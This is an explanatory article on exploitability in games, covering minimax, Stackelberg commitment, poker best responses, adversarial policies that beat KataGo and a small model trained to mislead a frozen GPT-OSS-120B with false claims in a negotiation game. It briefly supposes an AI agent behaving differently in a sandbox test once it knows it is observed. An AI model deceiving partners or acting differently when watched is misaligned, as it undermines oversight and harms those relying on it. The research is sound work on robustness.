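# Exploitability when a partner can commit first or read the agent's policy

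## What does exploitability measure, and what does it assume about timing and information?

In game theory and research on game-playing computer programs, exploitability measures how much a player can lose because of the way it plays. Researchers usually hold the player's behaviour fixed, find the opponent that does best against it, and compare the result with what sound play would have earned. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calls it a standard metric for games of imperfect information, such as poker, in which players hide something from one another.

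Researchers have since applied the term "exploitability" to games in which both sides can do well or both can do badly, including games between AI agents. Which side commits to a strategy first doesn't matter to a sound player in two-player poker, but in most other interactions it can matter a great deal, as can what each side learns about the other beforehand.

### Basic terms

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves available to them, and a payoff for each player under every combination of moves. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player values the result. In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The agent is the player whose exploitability is being measured, and the partner is the other player, who may try to gain at the agent's expense.

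A pure strategy always picks the same move, such as Rock, while a mixed strategy picks among moves with set probabilities, such as a third each for Rock, Paper and Scissors. In a longer game, a strategy specifies what to do in every situation that could arise, and AI researchers usually call it a policy. A policy is fixed if it does not depend on anything the partner does or commits to before play, and responsive if it does.

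A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the other player. In rock-paper-scissors, Paper is the best response to an opponent who always plays Rock. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The only Nash equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. The security value, or maximin payoff, is the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee whatever the other player does. In this game it is 0, and a player guarantees it by playing the equilibrium strategy.

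Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game because one player's gain always equals the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the players' combined payoff can vary. For example, two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge can both cross after a short delay or both be stuck for hours.

### The zero-sum definition

A two-player zero-sum game has a single number, its value, that the agent can secure by playing well and that a partner who plays well can hold it to. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define exploitability as the shortfall from that number:

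exploitability of x = v − u(x, b(x))

Here x is the agent's policy, v is the value of the game to the agent, b(x) is the partner's best response to x, and u is the agent's expected payoff. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. If the agent always plays Rock, the partner's best response is Paper and the agent receives −1, so its exploitability is 1. If the agent plays Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is still Paper, but it wins only half the time and loses a quarter of the time, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25. Only playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

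Another version scores a pair of policies together. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other player's policy stays fixed. The average is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, it equals the average of the two players' shortfalls, because their payoffs cancel.

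Time does not appear in either formula, but the first implies an order of events. The partner's strategy b(x) is a function of the agent's policy x, so to play it, the partner must know x and move after x is fixed.

The methods for computing exploitability require access to the agent's policy. Johanson and colleagues restrict the calculation to what they call static strategies. Their program goes through the game from the partner's side and, at each of the agent's decisions, looks up how likely the agent would be to take each action with each possible hand. (Two-player limit Texas hold'em has about 9 × 10^17 game states, and the conventional method would need ten years at three billion states a second.) For games too big even for shortcuts, Timbers and colleagues train a search program to approximate the best response, also giving it access to the agent's policy. They don't let it see the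 agent's hidden cards, because a best response may use the policy but not the hand.

Their results for Leduc poker, a very small poker game that researchers use for tests, show how much that access helps an opponent. They trained an agent with an ordinary reinforcement learning method for 100,000 episodes. A near-equilibrium opponent with no specific knowledge of this agent won 0.72 a game from it. The exact best response to the agent wins about 2.4 a game, averaged over the two seats, which is slightly more than a best response wins from an agent that moves at random. Exploitability is the 2.4 figure, the agent's worst-case loss, and a competent opponent that doesn't know the agent may win far less.

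The assumption that an opponent knows the player's choice dates from the beginning of game theory. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) describes von Neumann's 1928 paper on games, in which two players choose without any information about each other's choice. To work out what the first player should do, von Neumann nevertheless supposes, "against the rules of the game" in Kjeldsen's words, that the second player knows the first player's choice and picks whatever is worst for the first. The first player then does best by choosing the strategy whose worst-case payoff is highest. Some critics have found this way of playing too defensive.

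### Why the order does not matter in zero-sum games

With pure strategies alone, von Neumann's supposition would change the game completely. Whoever shows a move first in rock-paper-scissors loses, so the agent gets −1 if it goes first and 1 if the partner does. Von Neumann's way out was to let the players choose probabilities instead of moves. The minimax theorem then holds for every finite two-player zero-sum game:

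max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)]

where x and y range over the mixed strategies of the agent and the partner. On the left, the agent settles on x first, and the partner, knowing x, replies so as to leave the agent as little as possible. On the right, the partner settles on y first and the agent replies. Both orders give the agent the same payoff, and that payoff is the value of the game.

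Simultaneous play gives the same answer. An agent with a maximin strategy gets at least the value of the game, and a partner with the corresponding minimax strategy holds the agent to at most that value. The Alignment Forum post *Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games* reaches this conclusion without assuming that either player moves first. A rational partner with accurate beliefs about its own payoff will never let the agent get more than the value, because it could switch to its minimax strategy to prevent that. The agent cannot expect more than the value, so it may as well play its maximin strategy, which guarantees that much.

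Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, points out that in rock-paper-scissors, committing to Rock and telling the opponent is a bad idea, but committing openly to the even mix "does not hurt one bit". A sound policy loses nothing when the opponent knows it, but the theorem does not protect an unsound policy, as the Leduc agent shows. Poker researchers can still measure every policy against an opponent who has read it, and be sure that the best policy by that measure is also a best policy for ordinary play, where the opponent hasn't read it.

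### What breaks in general-sum games

The yield-or-insist game, a version of Chicken, is about the smallest example in which this reasoning fails. Two players want the same thing, and each can yield or insist. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first.

| | Partner yields | Partner insists |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent insists | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, and in each, one player insists while the other yields. The one who yields would drop from 1 to 0 by insisting too, and the one who insists would drop from 4 to 3 by yielding. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 3 to 4 by insisting.

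There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the partner yields with probability q, the agent's expected payoff is 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q from yielding and 4q from insisting. Both equal 2 when q is one half. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for the partner. In this equilibrium, each player yields half the time, each cell of the table occurs a quarter of the time, and each player has an expected payoff of 2.

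The security value is 1. An agent that yields with probability p has an expected payoff of 4 − p if the partner yields and p if the partner insists. Its worst case is therefore p, which is highest when the agent always yields.

The zero-sum formula requires a value to subtract from, but this game has several candidates because its three equilibria pay the agent 4, 2 and 1. The players also can't count on reaching an equilibrium by each choosing an equilibrium strategy. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) points out that strategies from different equilibria combine to form an equilibrium in zero-sum games, but not necessarily in other games. In this game, if each player uses the strategy from its preferred equilibrium, both insist and both get 0.

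The other half of the formula also becomes ambiguous outside zero-sum games. In a zero-sum game, the partner's best response is also the reply that hurts the agent most, but in other games the two can differ. Against an agent that always insists, a self-interested partner yields, and the agent gets 4. A partner trying to harm the agent would insist, which leaves the agent with 0 and lowers the partner's own payoff by 1. The Alignment Forum post limits its argument to zero-sum games for this reason, since in other games the other player is not generally trying to minimise one's reward. Someone could still assume the worst case and use the security value as the benchmark. Always yielding would then have an exploitability of 0, which is odd because it is the only policy that lets a partner get 4 every time.

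Averaging the gains from switching gives an equally odd result. When the agent yields and the partner insists, neither can gain by switching, so the score is 0. When both yield, each could gain 1, so the score is 1. In a general-sum game, the average measures stability rather than how much a partner can take from the agent. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) aims to measure stability in its tests of language models on a general-sum variant of the board game Diplomacy. It estimates how much purpose-built exploiter agents can gain by deviating, alone or in pairs.

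Conitzer explains why no single concept extends the zero-sum idea to other games, starting from the fact that two ways of choosing a strategy coincide in zero-sum games. One is to find a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best response to the other. The second is to find the best mixed strategy to commit to when the other player will see it and then reply in its own interest. This is called a Stackelberg strategy, and the player who commits is the leader and the one who replies is the follower. In a zero-sum game, a follower acting in its own interest also does the leader as much harm as possible, so the Stackelberg strategy is the maximin strategy, which is also an equilibrium strategy by the minimax theorem.

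Nash equilibrium and the Stackelberg strategy can differ when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. A Nash equilibrium still requires each side to play a best response to the other, but it ignores who moves first. In the Stackelberg strategy a leader commits first, and the leader's choice need not be a best response to what the follower does. Conitzer thinks one can argue either way about which is the more natural extension beyond games with exactly opposed interests. In the yield-or-insist game, each player gets 2 in the mixed equilibrium, while a leader who commits to insisting gets 4.

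*Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) reports exploitability for its zero-sum games. For its general-sum games, it instead reports the player's expected payoff against a best-responding opponent who breaks ties in the player's favour, with the Stackelberg strategy as the upper limit. Both measures describe performance against a rational and selfish opponent, but the general-sum measure treats the player being tested as the leader, so a policy may score well on it because it commits first.

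### The facts a definition must fix

Conitzer suspects that most game theorists would regard play with a commitment to a pure strategy as a different game from simultaneous play, because the players move in a different order and with different information. If so, the payoff table describes only part of the game, and nobody can compute a partner's gain from it alone. A definition of exploitability must also specify who commits first, what the players observe before they act, and whether either policy can respond to what it observes.

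To commit first in a Stackelberg model, the leader must choose a strategy it cannot later change, and the follower must see that commitment before choosing. If the leader could still change its mind, the follower would work out what the leader will want to do when it acts and ignore any announcement.

A player might observe nothing about the other side, the probabilities of its actions, the action it will take, or the code that produces that action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the easily overlooked difference between knowing probabilities and knowing actions with a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors by drawing each move with probability one third. Learning these probabilities does not help an opponent, but predicting each draw lets it win every time. A sound policy's probabilities can therefore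 be made public safely, as long as opponents cannot predict the actions drawn from them.

Code can reveal still more, since it may show what a player would have done in situations that never came up. A player can also learn about a policy without reading it. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), the attacker cannot inspect the weights of the neural network it faces, but it learns what works by training against the fixed network.

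Whether a policy can respond to its partner matters because the partner can take whatever a fixed policy allows. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard case from social dilemmas, which are games where each player is tempted to act selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Rational partners exploit an agent that cooperates unconditionally, but an agent that stops cooperating when it sees evidence that the other side is uncooperative is much harder to exploit.

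The observed player can also respond to being observed. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) model a person who pays to run an AI agent in a sandbox before dealing with it. They assume that the AI either never learns of the test or cannot react to it. If the AI could do both, its behaviour in the sandbox might not predict its behaviour outside.

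Four combinations of these facts serve as benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Who commits first | What the players observe | Whose policy can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Neither | Nothing | Neither |
| Agent leads | The agent | The agent's policy | The partner's |
| Partner leads | The partner | The partner's commitment | The agent's |
| Program | Neither | Each other's code | Both |

The zero-sum definition of exploitability belongs in the agent-leads row, but because of the minimax theorem, poker researchers can use it as if it belonged in the simultaneous row.

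Under any of these benchmarks, a general-sum game needs separate figures for the partner's gain and the agent's loss, because the two can differ. In the yield-or-insist game, the mixed equilibrium gives each player 2. Compared with that, if the agent yields and the partner insists, the partner gains 2 and the agent loses 1. If both insist, both lose 2. Extra information can even leave both better off. If the agent decides by tossing a fair coin and the partner sees the result, the partner insists when the agent yields and yields when the agent insists. They never both insist, and each averages 2.5.

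An agent that plays the even mix gets 2 in equilibrium but averages only 0.5 against a partner who always insists. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game against any opponent. Both players would also do better than 2 if they both yielded, which pays 3 each. The payoff of 2 is a useful comparison point because it comes from the only equilibrium in which both players get the same payoff, and neither has to observe the other or commit before the other to reach it. When a player gets more or less than 2 under another benchmark, the difference comes from timing, observation, or a policy's ability to respond.

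## What can a partner gain against a fixed policy, with and without knowing it?

A partner can play a best response to an agent's policy only if it knows the policy or guesses it correctly. If the policy is hidden, the partner has to respond to its beliefs about the policy. Game theorists call both replies a "best response", but the two replies can leave the agent with very different payoffs.

### Replying to a belief and replying to the policy

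Let x be the agent's fixed policy, y the partner's strategy and w(x, y) the partner's expected payoff. A partner who doesn't know x can still have beliefs about how likely each policy is. If E is the average over those beliefs, the most it can expect is

policy hidden: max over y of E[w(x, y)]

because a single y has to serve against every policy it might meet. A partner who learns x first can choose a different y for each policy:

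policy known: E[max over y of w(x, y)]

This is never lower, since an informed partner could always ignore what it has learned.

Suppose that in the yield-or-insist game, 60% of agents always yield and 40% always insist. A partner that can't tell them apart expects 2.4 from insisting and 2.2 from yielding, so it insists with everyone. A partner that knows each agent's policy insists with the yielders and yields to the insisters, and averages 2.8. The extra 0.4 comes entirely from avoiding clashes with the insisters, who now get 4 instead of 0, while the yielders get 1 either way.

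The partner can't improve on the informed reply by committing to a strategy first. Commitment helps by changing what the other side does, and a fixed policy doesn't respond to it. If the partner commits to y, it gets w(x, y), which is at most what it would get from the best y.

Now compare an agent that always yields with one that always insists. Each meets a partner who yields half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, and then a partner who knows the agent's policy:

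| Agent's policy | Agent's payoff, half-and-half partner | Agent's payoff, informed partner | Partner's payoff, half-and-half | Partner's payoff, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Always insists | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |

Knowing the policy raises the partner's payoff by 0.5 in both rows, but it lowers the yielding agent's payoff by 1 and raises the insisting agent's by 2. So we can't tell from the partner's gain whether the agent is better or worse off when its partner knows its policy.

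Both agents score 2 against the half-and-half partner, as would any fixed policy, because yielding and insisting each earn 2 against it. An informed partner yields to an agent that yields less than half the time and insists against one that yields more than half the time. An agent that yields 49% of the time therefore gets 3.51, while one that yields 51% gets 0.51.

### Exact best responses in poker

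To estimate what an informed partner could gain, researchers freeze the agent's policy and compute or train the strongest opponent they can against it. Most of the evidence comes from zero-sum games.

Johanson and colleagues made the exact calculation feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, given the agent's complete strategy. Their program groups situations that look the same to an onlooker who sees no private cards, so it looks up the agent's strategy once per group instead of once for each of the partner's up to 1,326 possible hands. It also ranks hands by strength instead of comparing every pair, treats deals that differ only in suit as one, and splits the game into 24,570 parts that different processors can solve. Evaluating one agent takes 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

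Johanson and colleagues measured the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per game. On this scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50. The programs' exploitability ranged from 135 to 422. The competition's top-ranked program had an exploitability of 300 and had beaten the least exploitable one by only 3 per game. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent without prior knowledge of the complete strategy was unlikely to win even 135 per game.

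Later results made it possible to compare an informed opponent with a strong uninformed one. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, describe Cepheus, a program that took 900 processor-years to compute. It loses 0.986 a game to its best response, too little for anyone to detect with confidence in a lifetime of play. They then played earlier programs against Cepheus, which plays almost perfectly but knows nothing about its opponents:

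| Program | Loss to a best responder | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

The best responder won between 4 and 23 times as much as Cepheus. The programs also rank differently in the two columns. Hyperborean 2009 did better than its predecessors against Cepheus but much worse against a best responder.

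An uninformed opponent could still win more than Cepheus does, because Cepheus doesn't try to learn about the player it faces. In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm describe a program that learns about its opponent during the match. It models the opponent by starting from an equilibrium strategy and adjusting it to fit how often the opponent takes each action. It plays a best response to this model and updates both as the match goes on. A partner like this starts with a belief about a hidden policy, and as its model improves, it gets closer to the reply it would choose if it knew the policy.

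No-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, is too large for the exact calculation. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) introduced a shortcut called local best response. The opponent works out which cards the agent might hold, then picks the action that would win the most if nobody bet again in that hand. Because this method looks only one action ahead, it gives only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. It still showed that the programs it faced, including the second- and third-best in the 2016 competition, could lose substantially more than a player who folds every hand.

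Exact best responses can now be computed quickly for games of intermediate size. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released code that takes under two minutes on ordinary hardware for each of five games, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. They used it to score 7,000 training runs and found that methods designed for games with hidden information did no better than general-purpose reinforcement learning. Matches between programs are a poor way to compare methods, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also relies on exact best responses, since an agent can do well against a fixed set of opponents by exploiting their particular flaws while remaining easy to exploit itself.

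### Training an opponent against a frozen agent

For bigger games, researchers train the opponent. The agent's policy is fixed, so they can treat it as part of the environment, and finding a best response becomes an ordinary single-player learning problem. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a set of tools for testing no-limit poker programs, includes a test that trains an opponent by reinforcement learning, then measures how much it wins over repeated play against the agent.

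The method of Timbers and colleagues adds search and a neural network that estimates how good positions are. For the Leduc poker agent, it found 93% of the exact exploitability. It took 150 seconds, while the exact calculation takes 30 millionths of a second in a game that small. But the method also runs on Go, where the exact calculation is infeasible. The large-game experiments used 68 specialised AI chips for a day.

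A trained opponent's winnings are only a lower bound on what an informed partner could get. The true figure may be much higher, and failing to find an exploit this way is weak evidence that none exists. Against a simple no-limit hold'em strategy that calls every bet, the method of Timbers and colleagues found only 69% of the exact exploitability. In chess, their opponent learned to exploit an early version of an AlphaZero-style program (one that learns by playing itself) but not versions with at least twice as much training. They suspect the opponent never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from.

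The amount of training an opponent needs shows how hard an exploit is to find, which exact exploitability does not measure. Timbers and colleagues compare a chess program that always resigns with a strong one that loses to one clever line of play. Both are maximally exploitable, but an opponent would need far more training to beat the strong program.

### Adversarial policies in Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary could submit any position to KataGo's neural network and see the output, but could not read the network's weights. It learned from games against a frozen KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead. As it improved, the researchers trained it against stronger versions.

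The first adversary played against KataGo without search and tricked it into passing too early and losing on points. It won 99.9% of games, and training it took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Training this adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. It won 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where visits measure how much the program searches. KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. At ten million visits per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

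Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so they were not winning by being good at Go. In the games KataGo lost to the ring attack, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

An attacker may not need access to the exact policy it will face. Without further training, the ring adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

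In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding positions from the ring attack to its training. The adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that searched only lightly. After further training, it won 47% against that version at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences: more of this training, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a vision transformer (a different type of neural network) in place of KataGo's usual one. They trained new adversaries against each defended program:

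| Defence | Program's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary with the 91% win rate used a new trick and 6% as much compute as the program it beat. Two different adversaries attacked the program from the nine rounds. One won 81% of games with under 5% of that program's compute, but only 4% once the program searched 4,096 visits per move. The other won 42% at the highest setting and used 26% of the program's compute. The defences made attacks require more compute, but none of them stopped a freshly trained adversary.

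This pattern fits the definition of exploitability. The best response b(x) is specific to the policy x, and retraining the agent replaces x with a new policy that has its own best response. A program that has learned to beat an earlier adversary may therefore be just as exploitable as before. Tseng and colleagues found that, over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them once they were known.

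### Frozen language models in general-sum games

In a general-sum game, the tester must also decide what to reward the trained opponent for. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an opponent rewarded for lowering the agent's score in a coin-collecting game collected no coins, and every agent it faced scored zero, so the test did not show how the agents differ. A version of the attack that rules out such self-sabotage was more informative. In a different game, it found a partner with which one agent's reward was 4.6, compared with 240 with a copy of itself. That agent's play depended on both players moving around each other clockwise.

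*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* rewards the trained opponent for its own payoff. In one of its games, two players divide coins over several rounds. Each gets a private rock-paper-scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then propose a split at the same time. Over many rounds, both do best if they tell the truth about their hands and give all the coins to the player who values them more.

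The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, which they ran at low reasoning effort. They needed no access to the larger model's weights. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get more of the coins, and the larger model accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, gave a similar result.

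The partner's gain can be a poor measure of the agent's loss. In the same game, two agents trained to maximise their combined reward averaged 49.9 each per round. When one of these agents met a greedy agent, the greedy agent got 50.6 and the cooperative one got 17.5. The greedy agent got only 0.7 more than a cooperative partner would have, but the cooperative agent lost more than 32.

The researchers also trained agents with a method called Advantage Alignment, which takes into account how an agent's choices affect the other player's rewards. These agents cooperate, but if the other player makes greedy proposals, they make greedy proposals too in later rounds. Against the greedy agents, they got 26.2 and the greedy agents got 30.0. When the researchers froze them and trained a new opponent to maximise its own payoff against them, the opponent learned to cooperate. Two of the method's eight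 training runs ended in greedy play, so it is not fully reliable.

### Commitments before play

The Advantage Alignment agents can react to what a partner does in earlier rounds, but the partner has no way to commit before the first round. The same is true of the poker and Go tests, where the agent sees the trained opponent's moves but never a commitment that it could answer by changing its policy.

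Suppose one agent in the yield-or-insist game always insists. Another insists unless it sees that its partner has irrevocably committed to insisting, in which case it yields, because 1 is better than 0. An opponent that trains against frozen copies of these agents and can only yield or insist will learn to yield to both, so both agents score 4. More training would not reveal the difference between them. A partner who could commit to insisting before play would score 4 against the second agent, which would score 1.

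## What can a partner gain by committing to a strategy first?

An agent that yields only after seeing an irrevocable commitment to insist is choosing its reply to fit the partner's strategy, and a partner that commits first can take advantage of this. As before, x is the agent's strategy, y the partner's, and u and w are their payoffs. Let r(y) be the agent's reply once it has seen the partner commit to y, which may be a mixed strategy. If the agent best-responds, r(y) is the x that gives the highest u(x, y). A partner who can predict these replies can get

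partner leads: max over y of w(r(y), y)

Game theorists call this the partner's Stackelberg value. The agent's response r(y) can change with the partner's strategy y, unlike a fixed policy. The partner may therefore commit to a strategy that is a poor reply to r(y) if that strategy leads the agent to do something the partner likes.

In the yield-or-insist game, suppose the partner commits to yielding with probability q. If q is below one half, the agent yields and the partner gets 4 − q. If q is above one half, the agent insists and the partner gets only q. The partner therefore does best by always insisting (q = 0). The agent then yields, so the partner gets 4 and the agent gets 1, compared with 2 each in the mixed equilibrium.

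The partner can't push a best-responding agent's payoff any lower than this, because the agent could reply to any commitment with its maximin strategy. Its best response therefore gives it at least its security value, which is 1 in this game. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018) point out in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* that the same lower bound holds for the follower in every two-player game of this kind.

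### Conitzer's example

When the partner insists and the agent yields, the players are in one of the game's equilibria, so the partner's commitment only settles which equilibrium they play. Conitzer uses a different game to show that a leader can also do better than in any equilibrium. The partner chooses Up or Down, the agent chooses Left or Right, and each cell lists the partner's payoff first:

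| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Partner plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Partner plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If they choose simultaneously, the partner plays Up, which gives it 1 more than Down whatever the agent does. The agent expects this and plays Left, so each gets 1. The game has no other equilibrium.

If the partner commits to Down, the agent gets 0 from Left and 1 from Right, so it plays Right and the partner gets 2. The partner gives up the 1 that Up would add, but gains more from the change in the agent's reply.

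The partner can do better still by mixing. If it commits to Down with probability d, the agent gets 1 − d from Left and d from Right, so it plays Right whenever d is above one half. The partner then gets 3(1 − d) + 2d = 3 − d, which rises as d falls towards one half:

| Partner's commitment | Agent's reply | Partner's payoff | Agent's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (simultaneous play) | Left | 1 | 1 | 2 |
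| Always Down | Right | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Down 51% of the time | Right | 2.49 | 0.51 | 3 |
| Down half the time | Right, if the tie goes the partner's way | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

The partner has to reveal its probabilities but hide the action it draws from them. If the agent could see each draw from the even mix, it would answer Up with Left and Down with Right. The partner would average 1.5, and the agent would get 1 every time.

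Committing to Down is hard to call exploitation, because the partner gains 1 and the agent loses nothing. Moving from Down to the even mix transfers 0.5 from the agent to the partner without increasing the total. The agent ends up with 0.5, which is its security value and half of what it gets in simultaneous play.

A better test of exploitation than the total payoff is whether the agent gets less than it would have in simultaneous play. The total rises from 2 to 3 both when the agent loses nothing and when it loses half its payoff, so it doesn't show which commitments exploit the agent. In the yield-or-insist game, the total rises from 4 in the mixed equilibrium to 5 when the partner commits to insisting, and the agent again loses half.

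Leonardos and Melolidakis work out when a leader can push the follower below all its equilibrium payoffs in two-by-two games without coincidental ties. Three conditions must hold. The leader needs an action that is always worse for it than its other action. It needs a mix of the two that leaves the follower indifferent and can give the leader at least its equilibrium payoff. The follower's security value must also be below its equilibrium payoff. Conitzer's game meets all three conditions, with Down as the leader's worse action. The yield-or-insist game does not meet the first, so the agent's payoff of 1 there is no worse than in its least favourable equilibrium.

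### Leading compared with simultaneous play

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that, in two-player games, a leader who can commit to mixed strategies does at least as well as in simultaneous play. Their theorem covers both Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately tells each player its own action, and neither player gains by disobeying. In the yield-or-insist game, a mediator could toss a coin to decide who yields and who insists, which would give each player 2.5 on average, while a partner who leads gets 4.

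If the leader commits to its strategy from the Nash equilibrium it likes best, every action the follower uses in that equilibrium is a best response. The leader's equilibrium payoff is an average over those actions, so at least one of them gives the leader that much or more. If the follower picks that action, the leader loses nothing by committing.

But an agent that is indifferent between several actions may not pick the one the partner wants. In the yield-or-insist game, a partner who commits to the even mix leaves the agent indifferent. The partner can break the tie by insisting 51% of the time, so that the agent yields and the partner gets 3.51. In simultaneous play, this change would achieve nothing because the agent would not see it.

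Many researchers assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In most games this assumption makes no difference to what the leader can get, because the leader can change its probabilities slightly to make the reply it wants strictly best for the follower. The assumption matters if two replies always give the follower the same payoff, or if the reply the leader wants is never strictly best. Leonardos and Melolidakis give an extreme example in which the follower gets 1 whatever happens, and the leader can get anything from −1 to 2 depending on the follower's choice. In games like this, the theorem compares ranges. The leader's lowest payoff from committing is at least its lowest Nash payoff, and its highest payoff from committing is at least its highest Nash payoff.

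Conitzer explains the result for correlated equilibria in terms of constraints. A mediator has to find a plan that both players want to follow. A leader who has committed can no longer deviate, so only the follower has to be willing. Removing the leader's constraints can't make the leader's best plan worse. The leader could send the follower different recommendations, but with two players it never needs more than one, so an ordinary mixed commitment is enough. Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players.

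The theorem doesn't quantify the leader's gain. *On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) studies the size of this gain separately for pure and mixed commitments. The gain can vary widely even within one type of game. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2024), two players divide their budgets among several battlefields. A leader with a relatively large budget gains only marginally by committing first. For a leader with a small budget, the ratio of its payoff as leader to its equilibrium payoff can be arbitrarily large.

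### Computing the best commitment

The partner could search for its best commitment by trying many mixes, but the number of mixes grows too fast. With ten actions and probabilities in steps of 1%, there are more than four trillion. Conitzer describes an exact method that goes through the agent's possible replies instead. For each pure reply x*, it finds the mix that pays the partner most among those to which x* is a best response. If p(j) is the probability that the partner plays action j, the problem is to

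maximise Σ p(j) · w(x*, j)

subject to Σ p(j) · [u(x*, j) − u(x, j)] ≥ 0 for every alternative reply x,

with the probabilities non-negative and adding up to 1. The constraint ensures that the agent has no reason to switch from x* to another reply. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The partner solves one for each reply and keeps the best answer. If no mix makes x* a best response, that program has no solution and the partner ignores it.

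Conitzer's game requires two programs:

- **Reply Left.** The agent is willing to play Left if d is at most one half. The partner gets 1 − d, so the best it can do is 1, by always playing Up.
- **Reply Right.** The agent is willing to play Right if d is at least one half. The partner gets 3 − d, so the best it can do is 2.5, with the even mix.

The partner therefore commits to the even mix. The time needed to find the best commitment grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table. Finding even one Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is much harder in theory, and is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. Conitzer says computer scientists generally stop looking for an efficient algorithm when they learn this about a problem.

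Security agencies have used calculations of this kind to plan randomised patrols, including at Los Angeles airport. The defender commits to a patrol schedule, and an attacker watches the patrols before picking a target. Conitzer reports that in a broad class of these games, every optimal commitment for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the defender can use the same schedule whether or not the attacker is watching.

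The linear programs use the agent's payoffs u as well as the partner's own, so the agent can benefit by misrepresenting u. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) studies followers who pretend to have different payoffs so that the leader will choose a commitment that suits them. Suppose the agent in the yield-or-insist game convinces the partner that it values a clash at 1.5 instead of 0. The partner now expects the agent to insist always. The partner would get 0 by committing to insist and 1 by committing to yield, so it commits to yield, and the agent insists and gets 4. A leader who knows that followers may do this can try to design a defence, but finding the best one is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

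### Fragile commitments

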